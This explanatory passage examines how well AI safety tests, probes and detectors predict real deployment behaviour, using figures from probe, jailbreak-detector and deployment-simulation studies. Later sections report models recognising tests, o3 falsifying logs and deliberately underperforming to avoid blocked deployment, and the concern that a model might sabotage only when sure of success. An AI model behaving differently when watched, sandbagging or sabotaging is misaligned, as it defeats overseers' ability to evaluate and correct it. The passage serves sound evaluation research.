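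The range of cases that synthetic training data covers may matter more than its style. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes, which are small classifiers whose input is the numbers a language model computes while processing a conversation. The probes were trained on up to 590 synthetic conversations to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. For instruction-following, probes trained on data generated from a general description of the task had an average AUC of only 0.71 on existing datasets, while the same kind of probe reached 0.98 when trained on examples from those datasets.

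A reply can fail to follow instructions in very different ways, such as refusing without reason or contradicting a document the user supplied. Checkervarty measured how much these differences matter by training probes on one kind of conversation and testing them on the others. The table compares results on synthetic conversations with results on conversations from existing datasets.

| What the probe detects | AUC on other kinds, synthetic | AUC on other kinds, existing datasets |
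|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Transfer was worse on the existing datasets for all three tasks, which suggests that the synthetic conversations were too similar to one another. A developer who checked transfer only on synthetic data would have ranked the three tasks correctly but overestimated how well every probe would perform on the existing datasets. Some of those datasets also contain constructed cases, so this was not a full test on natural conversations.

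Google DeepMind had a related problem with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. To generalize broadly, the probes needed both a better design and more varied training data. The training data also included harmless prompts that are hard to tell from attacks. Without these, a probe might learn to detect the topic of cybersecurity, much as a COVID-19 network could learn to detect age. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

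Synthetic training data can also improve performance on real conversations. *Backprompting* (2025) describes a classifier that detects health advice in conversations with a chatbot. After training on a mixture of synthetic and academic data, it misclassified 0.76% of 5,000 samples from a real product, compared with 3.88% after training on academic data alone. Very few of the samples contained health advice, so the error rates mainly show that the classifier raised few false alarms and are a poor measure of how much of the health advice it caught.

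### One harmful conversation in 10,000

Suppose a detector of harmful requests flags 95% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and 1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The developer tests it on 20,000 conversations, half of them harmful, and then uses it to scan a million real conversations, of which one in 10,000 is harmful.

| | Balanced test | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 10,000 | 100 |
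| Harmless conversations | 10,000 | 999,900 |
| True alarms (95% of harmful) | 9,500 | 95 |
| False alarms (1% of harmless) | 100 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 99% | 0.9% |

For half of the alarms in real traffic to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. Confirming a rate that low takes a test of more than 10,000 harmless conversations, because a detector that raised no false alarms on that many could still have a rate of 0.03%. At that rate, only about a quarter of its alarms would be true.

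A detector like the one in the example can still be useful. The 10,094 flagged conversations include 95 of the 100 harmful ones, so a reviewer would find one harmful conversation in about 106 instead of one in 10,000. Blocking all 10,094 users would be much harder to justify than checking their conversations again. If a second detector had the same error rates and made unrelated mistakes, 47% of the conversations flagged by both would be harmful, but both detectors would probably misclassify the same unusual conversations.

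Kramár and colleagues combined two classifiers, a low-compute probe and a language model. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8% of prompts, to the language model. The combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the estimates were quite uncertain.

In real traffic, the false-positive rate may exceed the 1% assumed in the example. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection to set the cut-offs of several jailbreak detectors so that each would flag 5% of such prompts. On real users' prompts, a detector called MTK flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on which of four language models it was monitoring. Chance error from using only 200 prompts would seldom raise a 5% rate above about 8%. If the false-positive rate in the example rose fivefold, only 0.2% of alarms would be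 true.

People wrote the curated prompts, so human-written text can be unrepresentative too. Setting the cut-offs on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rates closer to the target. It also showed that some detectors with a high AUC missed most jailbreaks of certain types. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting sensitivity for each type of jailbreak at a low false-positive rate, and using the AUC only as a supplement.

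### Forecasts from real conversations

The most direct evidence on whether realistic tests predict behaviour in deployment comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about using tools. After the new model's release, the same grader checked its real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

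The researchers compared these simulations with an existing test made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older test. Both tests used real prompts, so the wording of invented prompts cannot explain the difference. The simulations probably did better mainly because they used a representative sample. COVID-19 images from journal articles had a similar weakness to the older test, because they showed real patients but probably not typical ones.

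The simulation did less well against a forecast that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better overall. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the simulation was more accurate for 8 of these. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but a developer does not know in advance which rates will change that much.

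The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, and less to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

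Using the same graders before and after release could make the forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 3 of 100,000 real replies but only 1 of 100,000 simulated ones, and the grader wrongly flags another 10 in each set. The forecast would be 11 and the measured outcome 13, so a forecast that was too low by a factor of three would appear to be off by less than 20%. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect, although OpenAI had validated them.

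Outside researchers cannot repeat this test, because users' conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used the public WildChat dataset instead, although its conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions for three recent models were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Across a larger group of models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11, so if the predicted rate was 10 per 100,000, the actual rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. The errors were much larger for misbehaviour related to agentic use, where a model carries out tasks with tools, because WildChat contains little agentic use.

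Synthetic tests may still rank models correctly. Sheahan and Carroll compared their WildChat results with those from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in synthetic conversations. The two methods ranked 11 models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Similarly, synthetic images can rank image classifiers fairly well while greatly underestimating their errors. But agreement between two tests does not show that either predicts serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up.

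Synthetic prompts can also make models look worse. Language models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can then publish malicious code under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that all five models tested recommended nonexistent packages more often on prompts written by a language model than on questions from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. The paper concludes that the rate on Stack Overflow questions is a lower bound for real use. This holds only if ordinary requests lead to errors at least as often as those questions do, which this comparison cannot show.

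OpenAI says it has already used insights from its simulations to find blind spots in traditional tests and to inform decisions about deployment.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may respond differently if something in the text suggests a test. If it behaves better for that reason, the test will overstate its safety, even if the scenario is otherwise realistic. An X-ray classifier doesn't have this problem, because it gives the same answer for an image from a test set as for the same image from a clinic. But clinical researchers know the problem from studies of people, since doctors may work more carefully when they know someone is observing them.

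Current models can often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it to classify them. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests. It gave the same label to only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated deployments. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

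Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested 12 models on 746 transcripts and found AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89. They also found an effect much like source-label confounding: the real conversations came from several models, and which model a conversation came from explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Every model tested rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. To correct for this effect, the researchers adapted a method that biomedical laboratories use to remove differences between batches of measurements.

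The mix of tasks may also have raised the scores, because agentic tasks made up 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of those from tests. Rating every ordinary chat as more test-like than every agentic task would alone give an AUC of about 0.60. Scoring chats and agentic tasks separately would remove this advantage, as scoring each hospital separately did for pneumonia.

Models can also become more likely to mention tests as training proceeds. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported an example in September 2025, and *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes it in more detail. It occurred while OpenAI's o3 was being trained with rewards for success on capability tasks, before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, the share of runs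 in which the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model had not trained on tasks of this kind. On capability tests, the rate stayed at zero.

Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. The best evidence that it can comes from experiments, cited by Li and colleagues, in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognising a test. This changed the models' safety-relevant behaviour.

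The effect can apparently go either way. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked "metagaming", or reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario's story. The table compares o3 late in capability training with the released model.

| Test | Runs with metagaming | Runs with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation to falsify a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Temptation to answer questions badly on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

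In the first test, the researchers could not yet tell whether o3 had started to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In the second, the model read that a high score would stop its deployment. After further training, it metagamed and deliberately underperformed more often. Neither comparison shows that metagaming caused the behaviour, because other things also changed during training.

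Li and colleagues point out that a model may also misbehave in a test because it infers that its actions have no real consequences. An evaluator who learns that a model recognised a test therefore doesn't know whether its real behaviour would be better or worse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model too often mentioned being tested. A wrong disease prevalence in clinical test data is easier to handle, because a formula can correct it if nothing else has changed.

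Some developers now check whether a model mentions tests more often during safety tests than in real use. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% of runs in one group of such tests and 26.8% in another, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports similar rates in safety tests and real use for the model Beam, except in jailbreak tests. Similar rates are reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that the internal activity of all six models studied differed between test prompts and prompts from real use.

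### What only constructed scenarios can test

Some dangers are too serious to test in real use. If researchers gave an unreleased model access to live systems to see whether it leaked data or damaged anything, the test itself could cause that harm.

Samples of real conversations also miss rare events. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations also cannot show what a model will do with tools that did not exist at the time. For these cases, Williams and colleagues still recommend tests designed to provoke failures.

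A constructed scenario can show that a behaviour is possible. One scenario in which a model falsifies a log is enough to disprove the claim that it never does. Similarly, a report of a single patient can show that a drug may have a side effect, but not how often the side effect occurs. The constructed scenario still has to resemble a situation the model could encounter in use, and the result means less if the model treated the scenario as a game.

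Estimating how often a model will misbehave in real use also requires knowing how often the relevant situation arises. If a model misbehaves in 20% of scenarios of a certain type, and one real conversation in a million is of that type, the expected rate is one case in 5 million conversations. The 20% figure may be wrong if the scenarios are unrealistic or the model detects that they are tests, and the developer may have no good way to count such rare situations. Williams and colleagues suggest a related method for future work, in which evaluators would sample risky real conversations more heavily and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. This resembles balancing the classes in a medical dataset and correcting the predicted risks afterwards.

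A test that finds no sabotage is harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests whether models would sabotage work, warns that sophisticated models might do so only when confident of success, and that its current methods might not catch this. No measurement yet supports this concern, but clean results from the current tests cannot refute it. A model that never sabotages anything and one that waits until it is sure to succeed would behave identically in any scenario where success looks doubtful. Similarly, a model that detects disease and one that detects the source of the data give identical answers on a dataset where disease and source are fully confounded.
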